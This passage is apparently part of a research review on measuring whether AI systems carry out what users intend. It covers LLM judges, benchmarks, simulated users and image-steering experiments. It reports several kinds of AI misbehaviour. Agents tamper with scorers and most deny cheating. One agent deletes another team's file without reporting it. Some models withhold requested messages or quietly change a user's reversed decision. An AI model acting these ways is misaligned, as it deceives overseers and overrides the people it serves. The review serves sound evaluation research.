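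All of these models date from 2023 to 2025, so the numbers are of little use for judging current ones. The method should stay useful for longer, but it has two limitations. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly over the space so that rare wishes ("more formal but shorter") count as much as common ones. This works well for finding weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user will be disappointed. The test also detects side effects only along the dimensions someone thought to include. Changing the manager's €412,000 to "about €400,000", for example, would have left all four properties almost unchanged.

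### Letting a model judge the fit

Formulas cannot measure whether a page suits a board, so many tests use a language model to judge this. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) had a model rate 540 outputs from 1 to 5 on how well they served the user's actual intent. The paper compares short prompts with structured ones produced by a method from Peng's company, but it is more useful for showing the various ways such ratings can go wrong.

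The judge was DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the three models under test. It gave its own outputs averages between 4.92 and 5.00, while the other two models got between 3.67 and 4.48. Peng attributes this gap to self-preference, but it could also arise if DeepSeek-V3's answers were better, and only a second judge could help distinguish the two explanations. The judge also gave all 180 outputs from short prompts full marks for respecting constraints, because those prompts contained none. The most serious problem is that nobody had written down what the imaginary users wanted, so for the short prompts the judge had to infer the most likely intent and grade against its own inference. Peng acknowledges this and recommends writing a reference intent for each task before writing any prompts.

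Xu and colleagues handled the first problem better by having three judges score the same responses to less mechanical instructions, such as keeping to a tone or writing for a particular audience. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking, so they advise using such scores only to rank models. The ranking is also somewhat suspect, because Claude Opus 4.6, which came first, wrote the tasks in this part of the test, and the researchers kept a task only if Opus 4.6 could solve it at least once in up to eight attempts. Changing the judge doesn't correct for this selection in Opus 4.6's favour.

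Image generators carry a further risk when developers tune a model to score well with a program that predicts which pictures people prefer, and then report its improvement on a similar program. Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of methods for tuning such models, warn that the evaluators may share assumptions with the training objectives. Both scores can then rise without anyone liking the pictures more. The survey doesn't measure the size of the effect, but the drop in quality that Yoon and colleagues found when they trained on a checker is the same failure in text. The reinforcement learning result of Chang and colleagues is open to the same doubt, because the formulas that supplied the reward also supplied the score. Their trained model hits its targets for sentence length and syllables, but that doesn't establish whether readers find the texts harder.

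The obvious safeguard is to evaluate with something the developer did not optimise, and preferably with the person who made the request.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Agents can cheat on a test by searching the web for the solution, editing the files that the test depends on, or tampering with the scorer, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks.

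| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the launch, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

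Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A check on free disk space would have recorded a success. In this report's terms, the deletion is overreach, so the table covers control as much as fit. The table does not give the rate of cheating in everyday use, which depends on how often real tasks give agents a chance to cheat.

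Pass rates are badly inflated where cheating is common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% after removing passes that involved cheating. Telling the models to solve the puzzles legitimately did not stop the cheating. The harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still produced cheated passes. This looks like disregard of an explicit instruction, although hacking puzzles are an unusual setting because the task itself is to probe a system for weaknesses. An agent shortening a board report has less reason to do that. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute also used cyber tasks to test five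 leading models, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it afterwards.

Estimates depend heavily on how thoroughly auditors search for cheating. Kouremetis contrasts his figures with an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. NIST had people confirm each case its review tool flagged, but warned that the tool could miss others. Low published rates of cheating are therefore better read as lower limits.

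The wording of the task also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told teams of agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before the agents had seen each other's work, 33% cheated. People often say things like "just get the tests to pass" when they mean that the program should work. An agent that takes this literally follows the instruction but doesn't carry out the intention it expresses.

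Tests can also miss problems in honest work. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 small changes to existing programs, each of which altered a behaviour described in the documentation while every existing test still passed. One replaced exact matching of answers with matching by meaning, which changes what the reported score means.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

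In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues took complete requests for code, database queries, solutions to maths problems and other outputs, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed the pieces over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the whole request came in one message. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept about 95% of their original performance, so the splitting itself was not the main cause of the drop.

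Laban and colleagues ran each conversation many times to separate ability from consistency. They defined *aptitude* as the score a model reaches in its best tenth of runs, and *unreliability* as the gap between that and the score in its worst tenth. Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability more than doubled, so the models could usually still do the task, but users could no longer count on it. The transcripts suggest this happened because models answered too early, guessed at missing details, and kept building on those guesses after the user had supplied the real information.

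This seems to contradict ComplexIF, where the length of the conversation made no difference. The models are different, and newer ones may cope better. The test design could also explain the difference. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies in advance and the model under test wrote only the last one, so its own wrong guesses never became part of the conversation. Running Laban's conversations with clean, prewritten replies would show whether those guesses are the cause. If they are, restating everything in a new conversation should work better than correcting the model again in the old one.

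The simulated user hands over the next piece regardless of what the system has just produced, whereas the manager reacted to what she saw, so this test does not measure iterative steering.

### Whether agents ask

If a request leaves something out, a system can guess or ask. UserBench (Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated travellers who begin with vague goals and reveal their preferences gradually and often indirectly. On average, the mid-2025 models tested gave answers that matched all of a user's intents only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking.

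In the τ-bench family, the agent acts as a customer service worker with a rule book and access to a database. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the database's final state with the correct one. In the first version (Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^8 of only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%. GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. The second version, τ²-bench (Barres and colleagues, 2025), lets the customer act too, for example by changing settings on a phone while the agent gives directions.

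Scores have since risen considerably. Anthropic reported 91.9% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. At that level, flaws in the answer key start to matter. Anthropic had already described an airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a way to help the customer. The expected answer was to refuse to change a cheap ticket because the rules did not allow it. The model noticed that the rules did allow an upgrade, and that upgraded tickets could be changed. The customer would presumably have been pleased, but an airline might call this a loophole. The test accepts only one final state, so it cannot account for that disagreement.

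Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) tests programming agents by rewriting real bug reports to leave out important details. It compares agents that get the full report, agents that get only the incomplete one, and agents that get the incomplete one but can question a simulated user who has the full report. Asking questions improved performance by up to 74% over agents that couldn't ask. But the models were bad at telling which reports were incomplete, and they tended not to ask unless prompted.

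*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses scaffolding to encourage the model to ask for missing details. One agent looks for missing information while another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the tasks whose reports had details removed, close to the result with full reports. A single agent that used the same model and could also ask solved 61.2%, so the difference came from the scaffolding.

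Gaps in a description are also hard for an outside monitor to spot. Sun and colleagues deleted key conditions from descriptions of software projects and had eight models, acting as monitors, look for behaviour in the code that the shortened descriptions no longer covered. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 out of 1 without extra help. The best model, Kimi K3, reached 0.56 when the researchers organised the evidence for it.

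### Goals that change without notice

Most of these tests assume that the user's goal stays the same, and those that change it usually make the change explicit, as the interruption test by Zou and colleagues does. *Beyond Oracle Communication* describes Drift-Bench++, a test from September 2026 in which the simulated user may start with a faulty request, lose patience, and change their mind without saying so.

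The researchers convert each task from an existing test into a list of conditions that make up the user's true intent, for example that a jacket be blue, waterproof and under $80. They then produce a flawed request by leaving out a condition, replacing it with a wrong one, or wording it indirectly. Two model judges must agree on what the flaw is. A program then runs both the true intent and the intent as expressed to confirm that the flaw has the expected effect. Leaving out "waterproof", for instance, should let more jackets qualify, while indirect wording should change nothing. Many test designers skip this last step and assume that a model told to write a vague request has done so.

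The agent can ask the user questions or propose a solution. Each question uses up some of the user's patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little patience remains for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user's intent can shift as patience runs down or because a question makes the user reconsider. Each conversation has a fixed number of opportunities for these shifts, so agents that ask more questions do not face more of them.

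With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the underlying model, the results were:

| Tasks | Success without asking | Best result with asking | Largest share of hidden intent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 58.0% | 48.5% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 71.6% | 49.7% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 59.5% | 40.7% |

*Beyond Oracle Communication* concludes, almost correctly, that asking consistently improves performance. However, one published method, Belief Graph, scored 45.6% on the shopping tasks, seven points below not asking at all, and two others gained less than a point. Asking helped more in customer service, where the agent changes records and a misunderstanding has consequences. The gap between agents that ask well and agents that don't ask was also wider when requests had several flaws at once.

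The last column may matter more than the success rates. Even the best questioners recovered less than half of what the user had left unsaid, and many successes did not depend on recovering it. One method, BED-LLM, succeeded in 56.0% of the shopping tasks, and in 26.0% of all tasks it succeeded without drawing out the full hidden intent. Lucky or well-informed guesses like these can make a single result fit what the user wanted, but they give the user little control, because the user can't tell that the agent guessed or that it might guess differently next time.

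### How closely simulated users resemble people

Every test with hidden goals depends on a simulated user, and by 2026 researchers had begun comparing simulated users with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from τ-bench. Changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations underestimated agents' success with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

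*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and compared these people with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more favourable feedback. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically.

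In both studies, success rates with simulated users did not carry over to people. Simulation overstates some results and understates others, so subtracting a few points can't correct the error. Comparing two agents with the same simulated user is safer, but even that is less reliable in tests of clarifying questions. An agent that asks six questions looks excellent when the simulated user answers all six promptly and in full, but a real manager might answer two and then write the page herself. The patience budget in Drift-Bench++ is a sensible response, although its designers chose the size of the deductions instead of measuring them in people.

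Drift-Bench++ also gives its simulated users five decision-making styles, and judges who saw only the messages could identify the style well above the chance rate of 20%. This shows that the styles differ from one another, but not that they resemble those of real users. Better evidence of the test's realism comes from 16,596 sessions on a commercial agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% contained some misalignment of intent, and these sessions covered all four families of communication fault in the test. The faults therefore occur in real use, but it is unknown whether they occur in the same proportions or whether the same questions would resolve them. The company has not released the data.

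A more fundamental limit is that a simulated user, however realistically it behaves, starts with a finished intent. It can only hide that intent, garble it or swap it for another prepared in advance. It cannot form a preference while reading a draft, as the manager did with the supplier dispute. Drift-Bench++ comes closest, since a question can prompt a change of intent there, but its designers had already checked and stored the new intent.

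Real users can supply the answer key instead. In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues took 100 recorded programming sessions, in many of which the user visibly objected to something the agent had done. They cut each recording off before the user's feedback and had monitors name the decision the user ought to check. Without special help, the monitors scored from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1. Unlike a simulation, this test uses an actual person's intent, but the answer key contains only what that person noticed and mentioned.

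## Experiments on steering by repeated correction

In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), Vafa, Bentley and colleagues show a participant an image generated by a model and ask the participant to reproduce it by prompting the same model. Because the experimenters assign the goal, they know it in every detail and know that the model can produce it.

### What the model can make and what the user can get

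A user may get a disappointing picture because the model can't make what they want, or because it can but they couldn't steer it there. Suppose a user scores every possible picture from 0 to 10. The best possible picture scores 10, the best one the model can make scores 8, and the one the user ends up with scores 5. The *producibility gap* is 10 − 8 = 2 points, which no amount of steering could recover. The *steerability gap* is the remaining 8 − 5 = 3 points, lost because the user didn't get the model to produce its best picture.

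In general, if r(x) is the user's score for an output x, and h is the output the user ends up with, then

r(best conceivable) − r(h) = [r(best conceivable) − r(best producible)] + [r(best producible) − r(h)]

This holds for any scores, because the score of the best producible output appears once with each sign and cancels. In the reproduction task, the score is minus the distance from the goal image, so the goal image scores 0, the maximum. The model can produce the goal image, so the producibility gap is zero and the entire shortfall is the distance between the goal image and the participant's image, which other people can judge by looking at the two. Tests such as the goal-space test for rewriting text don't make this separation, because nobody first establishes that the model can reach the goals. *GenCtrl* (2026), which analyses generative models with control theory, likewise found that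 researchers can't assume a model is controllable.

A small steerability gap means little by itself. A model that can make only one picture has no gap, since every user gets the best it can do. Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of this when they restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to a few *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random noise an image generator starts from. Participants came closer to their goals, but the model became worse at approximating pictures made by other models.

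Seeds also complicate the main measurement. In the main study, participants did not know the seed behind the goal image, so even someone who guessed the original prompt word for word would normally have got a different image. Letting participants choose seeds made no significant difference, but they had no way of knowing which one to choose. Rerunning the original prompt with new seeds would show how much of the distance comes from chance.

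### Five attempts at a known image

In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 goal images with ten image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They had five attempts at each image and saw every result before writing the next prompt. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with each picture if they had been aiming for the goal image.

The raters would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the pictures and very satisfied with only 10%. These figures include first attempts, which a real user might have corrected. But correction helped less than one might expect. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Luma Labs' Photon-flash.

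Some of the error came from the models. Raters compared each prompt with two pictures, the goal image and the one the model had made from that prompt, and chose the picture that the prompt described better. They chose the goal for 54% of first prompts and 62% of last prompts. The 54% is weak evidence, because raters would choose the goal about half the time if a prompt described both pictures equally well. The 62% suggests that by the fifth attempt many people had written a fair description of the goal, which the model then failed to follow. This error falls in the part of the Specification Gulf where a system misinterprets a clear request.

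Words may also be a poor tool for specifying the final details of a picture. *Position* (2026), which argues that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, gives the example of dogs on grass. Changing "dogs" to "Dalmatians" brings the user much closer to the intended picture, but describing one exact picture of Dalmatians is less efficient than drawing or filming it. If so, the reproduction task is hard partly because it requires one exact picture, while many users would accept any of a large number of pictures.

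### How much of the improvement is learning

Comparing a person's first picture with their best, instead of their last, shows more improvement. The best attempt scored 23% higher than the first on average, as measured by DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Some of this gain would appear even if nobody learned anything. If the five attempts were independent random draws from the same range of quality, the last would beat the first half the time, while the best of the five would beat the first four times out of five.

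To estimate how much of the improvement came from luck, Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' first prompts without seeing the goal image or the picture the prompt had produced. For each of 100 goal images, it wrote four new versions of the prompt, as many as the participant had written after the first. The researchers generated pictures from these, kept the one closest to the goal, and compared its gain over the first attempt with the participant's gain. Four blind rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement, and twenty achieved 87%.

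The control may measure more than luck, because GPT-4o was instructed to write "more detailed" versions and the extra detail may itself help. The result therefore doesn't establish that people learned only half as much as they seemed to. The remaining 48% could also come from participants looking at the goal image and adding things they had left out, rather than from learning how the model behaves. Rerunning the first prompt unchanged, with new seeds, would isolate luck better.

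The result still has a practical use, because someone who keeps every version and picks the best can gain from repeated attempts without understanding why any of them worked. They lose much of that benefit if they keep only the latest version.

### Rewriting headlines

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller study with text. They had five language models rewrite news headlines in various styles, then asked 62 people to prompt the same model to turn the original headline into the rewritten one. Across 118 goal headlines, raters were very satisfied less than a fifth of the time. They judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, with a standard error of 3 points, so there was no sign that five rounds of correction helped.

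The headline study is weaker evidence than the image study because participants could not use words from the goal headline unless the original also contained them. The task needed this rule because participants could otherwise have told the model to repeat the goal. But a real user who wants a particular word can type it. The manager could ask for "€412,000" and would probably get it. The headline study is closer to the case of someone who wants a certain tone and can't name it.

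### Choosing pictures instead of describing them

If users struggle because the goal is hard to describe, they might do better by choosing between pictures. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 people using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each participant wrote only one prompt. In each later round, the system offered two variations of the current picture, made by slightly altering the numbers from which the model had generated it, and the participant chose one or kept the current picture.

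In one version the alterations were random. In another, the system had learned how large to make them at each stage through reinforcement learning, practicing with a simulated user that always picked the picture closest to the goal. Participants worked on two kinds of goal image: pictures made from ordinary captions and abstract tile patterns, which are harder to describe.

| Method | Captions: average gain | Captions: last picture closer than first | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: last picture closer than first |
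|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing among trained variations | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The trained version more than doubled the average gain on both kinds of image, but the comparison probably favors it slightly. People choosing pictures could keep a good one until the end, while people rewriting prompts were scored on their last picture even if an earlier one was better. DreamSim also supplied both the training reward and the final score, the same weakness as in the tests that use one checker for both. This does not fully explain the result, because the participants were real people making their own choices, but ratings by other people would make it more convincing.

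Choosing among variations also limits what users can change. A participant whose first prompt left out a dog would have had to wait for a variation that happened to include one.

### Prompts adapted to a better model

Vafa and colleagues built on a larger experiment, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce one of 15 target images in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting the prompts. The targets came mostly from stock-image sites, so a poor match could reflect either gap. But the study dealt better with luck, because the researchers generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, as measured by a program called CLIP.

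People using DALL-E 3 came closer to their targets than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the change in similarity to the target, relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

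About half of the total gain came from putting the same prompts into a better model, DALL-E 3, and the other half came from people writing differently for it. Their prompts were 24% longer and more often built on the previous one. These prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so people seem to have adapted to what DALL-E 3 could use.

People do learn something about a model within 25 minutes, but it changes the result only slightly. The total gain was 0.19 standard deviations, so the adapted prompts contributed about 0.09. An effect this small is compatible with the blind-rewriting result, despite the apparent contradiction.

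The hidden rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, because GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed the meaning. OpenAI designed the feature to improve pictures in general, not to help users reproduce a particular one. Rewriting a user's prompt also makes the system harder to correct. Jahani and colleagues did not tell participants about the rewriting, so someone who saw an unwanted detail could not know whether it came from the image model or from GPT-4's changes to the prompt.

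### Newer models

All the image models in these two experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and neither experiment appears to have been repeated with human participants and models from 2025 or 2026, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence. In both experiments, each prompt produced a picture from scratch, so correcting one detail could spoil others that were already right. Many current products edit the existing picture instead.

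*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest substitute, with a model playing the user. This model is given a target image and has up to ten turns to instruct an image generator, which receives its own previous picture and the conversation. GPT-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3-VL played the user, and the generators were Google's Gemini 3.1 image model and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Targets included shapes, charts, geometry diagrams and photographs.

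Whether extra turns of editing the existing picture helped depended on the generator. Pictures from the Gemini model tended to improve, while those from GPT-Image-1.5 stayed about the same or got worse. When GPT-5.2 gave the instructions, GPT-Image-1.5's final picture was worse than its first in roughly a third of cases.

Hakimov and colleagues also limited GPT-5.2 to 10, 50 or 200 tokens per turn (a token is a word or part of one). With 10 tokens, the first picture was sparse and later turns visibly improved it. With 200, the final picture was better but the improvement was smaller, because the first picture left less to fix. A low rate of improvement can therefore mean that the system did well on the first turn. This explanation doesn't fit the older models, since raters disliked most of their pictures, but it matters for anyone who repeats the study today.

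These findings rest heavily on automated judges. The best judge agreed with people only 60.9% of the time on whether the first or last picture was closer to the target. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports that standard similarity measures also match human judgement only moderately when people refine prompts towards a target. Vafa and colleagues found that such measures rank whole models in roughly the same order as people do. They are less reliable for deciding whether one correction helped. GPT-5.2, unlike most people, can list the differences between two charts using coordinates.

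*OnomaCompass* (2026) provides some qualitative evidence from people using a newer model. Participants designed textures with Google's Nano Banana and praised how faithfully it did what they asked, provided they could say clearly what they wanted. Their main complaint was having to put it into words. This suggests that newer models have reduced misinterpretation more than they have reduced the difficulty of describing a goal. Repeating the reproduction task with a newer model could test this directly, by again asking raters whether people's prompts fit the goal better than the results do.

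### Turning words into sliders

Users face the same difficulty when they imagine their own image, as they do outside the laboratory, instead of copying one they are given. In the study reported in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, many participants who imagined their own images said the system still misinterpreted what they wanted after repeated refinement. One kept adding to the prompt without seeing the picture get any closer.

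Steering by repeated correction is difficult partly because ordinary language is vague about amounts. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who wanted a text cut by half but saw it shrink to a fifth of its length. The participant could only add more adverbs to try to correct it. Zhang and colleagues built Malleable Prompting, which turns phrases in a prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider, "three paragraphs" a counter, and "add a table" a switch.

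The sliders act on the probabilities with which the model picks each next word. The system computes these with and without the phrase, and the setting λ multiplies the difference:

log p(word, at setting λ) = log p(word, without the phrase) + λ × [log p(word, with the phrase) − log p(word, without the phrase)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, at λ = 1 it has its ordinary effect, and the slider goes up to 3. If "funny" doubles the probability of some word at λ = 1, then λ = 2 quadruples it, before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

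Twelve people used both Malleable Prompting and an ordinary chat interface to match prepared texts. Each prepared text had four target properties, such as a formal tone or a bullet-point plan. Participants' results met an average of 3.61 properties with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat, a difference of about one property for every three texts. Their sense of control rose much more, from 4.08 with chat to 6.25 with Malleable Prompting on a seven-point scale.

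The gain in fit is modest, and the set-up favoured the controls because Zhang and colleagues chose the target properties from the same list of preferences that guided the controls' design. Both interfaces used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a stronger chatbot might handle requests like "a bit shorter" better. Participants then spent 15 minutes on their own writing, but nobody scored the results. In interviews, eight of the twelve said they would rather just type for simple, well-defined tasks.

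*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) offers sliders for preferences that the user has not mentioned. The system writes 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways the model's internal activity differs between them, and has another model name each difference. For a message celebrating a project launch, the sliders were Formality, Enthusiasm and Tone. Sixteen people revised five texts, including one of their own choosing, with sliders and with ordinary prompts.

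With the sliders, average time per task fell from 5.72 to 3.22 minutes, and all 16 participants reported less mental effort. But they did not reliably report a better match with what they had in mind, and they rated their success equally high in both conditions. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts. They split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing.

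The sense of control probably rose clearly in one study and not in the other because the controls came from different places. Malleable Prompting made them from the user's own words, which users could still change. DimSteer chose the controls itself, and the experimenters told participants to rely on the sliders instead of typing. Several participants asked for both. The sliders also had side effects, since participants gave only a middling rating to the statement that each slider changed just what its label described. Most checked this with a view that marked the changes in the text.

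### When the user changes direction

Repeated correction works only if a later instruction overrides an earlier one. In their interruption test, Zou and colleagues found that agents adapted fairly quickly when a message changed a web task. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested a harder case, in which the model had spent the conversation helping the user justify the opposite decision.

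In the main scenario, a simulated executive talks with the model about the removal of a senior employee four months earlier. After ten rounds, the executive reverses their decision and asks for a message that carries out the new one. In most runs, the requested message was an offer to reinstate the employee, and in the rest it was an announcement ruling out the employee's return. In another scenario, a founder who has been preparing to take a company public decides to keep it private and asks for an email telling the board.

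| Model | Personnel message supplied (of 45) | Supplied messages with unrequested changes | Board email: as asked / different decision / withheld (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

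The models wrote 197 of the 270 personnel messages, and 36% of those contained changes the user had not requested, often an added apology. Only 9 of the 90 board emails did what the founder asked. In 36, the model wrote an email that only paused or delayed the listing.

The conversation history made the difference. When Yang sent the personnel requests as the first message of a new conversation, the five models tested supplied all 130. This supports the advice to start a new conversation instead of correcting a long one, at least when the user has reversed a decision.

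Withholding a message is more defensible than altering it, because the user can see the objection and insist. The executive also gave no reason for the reversal, and a human assistant might too ask what had changed before sending something so consequential. If an email quietly changes "we are staying private" to "we are pausing", the user has to notice the change themselves. The models did not need to alter the email to make their views known, because when the executive later asked for an opinion, 268 of 270 replies gave one based on the earlier discussion.

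Yang then tested whether people notice. In an investment scenario, 360 participants used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting a start-up. They later chose to withdraw their money and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted. In one condition, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment. Of the 60 people in that condition, 45 sent the suspension letter and seven sent a real cancellation. People in this condition were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people who received the letter they had asked for. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent anything, but every letter sent was a cancellation.

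The 75% figure overstates how many people acted against their own wishes. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. The letter may have persuaded some of them, but even among people who received a proper cancellation letter, 43% preferred suspension afterwards. The scenario had steered everyone towards cancelling, but many did not hold that decision firmly. The clearest failures are the 11 cases in which people sent the suspension letter but still said they wanted to cancel. Participants could request changes but could not edit the letter themselves, which may have made them more likely to accept its wording.

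### Users who find their goal along the way

The reproduction task is limited because it gives people a finished goal. The manager formed her view on the supplier dispute only when she saw it in a draft, and a goal image cannot reproduce that process. The task assumes that the user's score r in the earlier equation stays the same from the first attempt to the last. If r changes, a result can be far from the original goal and still be exactly what the user now wants.

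Several studies suggest that people doing creative work often figure out what they want as they go. In *PromptMap* (2025), people first explored different objects and styles, then selected the results they liked and refined them. In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023), eight people made pictures both by choosing among suggestions and by rewriting prompts. Choosing seemed to help most when they had no clear picture in mind. People can also welcome changes they didn't ask for. One *OnomaCompass* participant had a vase turned into pudding and was pleased that the model had added a spoon.

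DimSteer provides the strongest support for the objection. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One had wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and recognised the idea in a slider called Dissonance. A test with a fixed target would not measure this benefit.

But people may also endorse any sensible suggestion they see. Mallavarapu and Gu ran a small follow-up in which eight other people judged lists of slider names without using the sliders. They found 81% of DimSteer's names useful, compared with 84% of an ordinary chatbot's. They found 29% of DimSteer's names both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of the chatbot's. So DimSteer does seem to surface some preferences that people would not have named, though far fewer than the 15 out of 16 might suggest.

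The objection limits what the reproduction task can measure, but the main finding still holds. Participants could see the goal, so they didn't have to imagine it, and they still struggled to reproduce it. A user who wants something definite, such as the exact sum on the manager's page, faces the same kind of task. The 60% figure can't be used to predict how often ordinary users end up dissatisfied, because people with looser goals would accept many more pictures, while people who can't yet picture anything might find steering harder.

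Measuring discovery requires a different experiment. Researchers could record what participants want before the first draft, let them steer freely, and then ask them to choose between the final result and a well-made version of their original request. Some participants could get sliders that suit their text, and others could get sliders made for an unrelated text. If both groups said equally often that the sliders had revealed what they wanted, the sliders would probably be shaping preferences more than uncovering them. Researchers could ask again a week later, without the labels, to see which new preferences had lasted.

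## Experiments on helping people specify what they want

Users could do more to specify what they want before the first draft, by writing fuller requirements or answering the system's questions, instead of correcting drafts afterward. Most studies of such designs ask people whether the result came closer to what they wanted, and only a few check the result itself. Those few deserve more weight, because answering thoughtful questions may make people feel well understood regardless of what the system produces.

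### Training people to write requirements

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tested whether people can learn to write better requirements. Their approach, Requirement-Oriented Prompt Engineering, has people focus on stating what the output must do and leave wording tricks to software. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people with little prompting experience to two kinds of training, 15 to each.

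All participants took a test before and after 40 minutes of training. In each test, they saw existing programs, such as a customised Connect4 game or a travel-advice chatbot, and wrote prompts to reproduce them. The requirements group practised on a Tetris game and an email proofreader. They wrote only the requirements part of each prompt, while a tutoring program compared their list with a reference list. The program hinted at missing requirements and could build a game that took a vague requirement literally. For example, a learner who wrote only that keys should move the pieces might get a Tetris game in which pieces move upwards. The comparison group watched a 20-minute video on prompting and then practised the same two tasks with ChatGPT.

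The researchers scored each prompt on the share of reference requirements it stated correctly and on the share of desired features in GPT-4o's output. The average of the two scores rose from 21.9% to 40.9% in the requirements group and by 0.7 percentage points in the comparison group. The training improved the output, but less than it improved the requirements. The output score rose by 12.7 points and the requirements score by 25.4.

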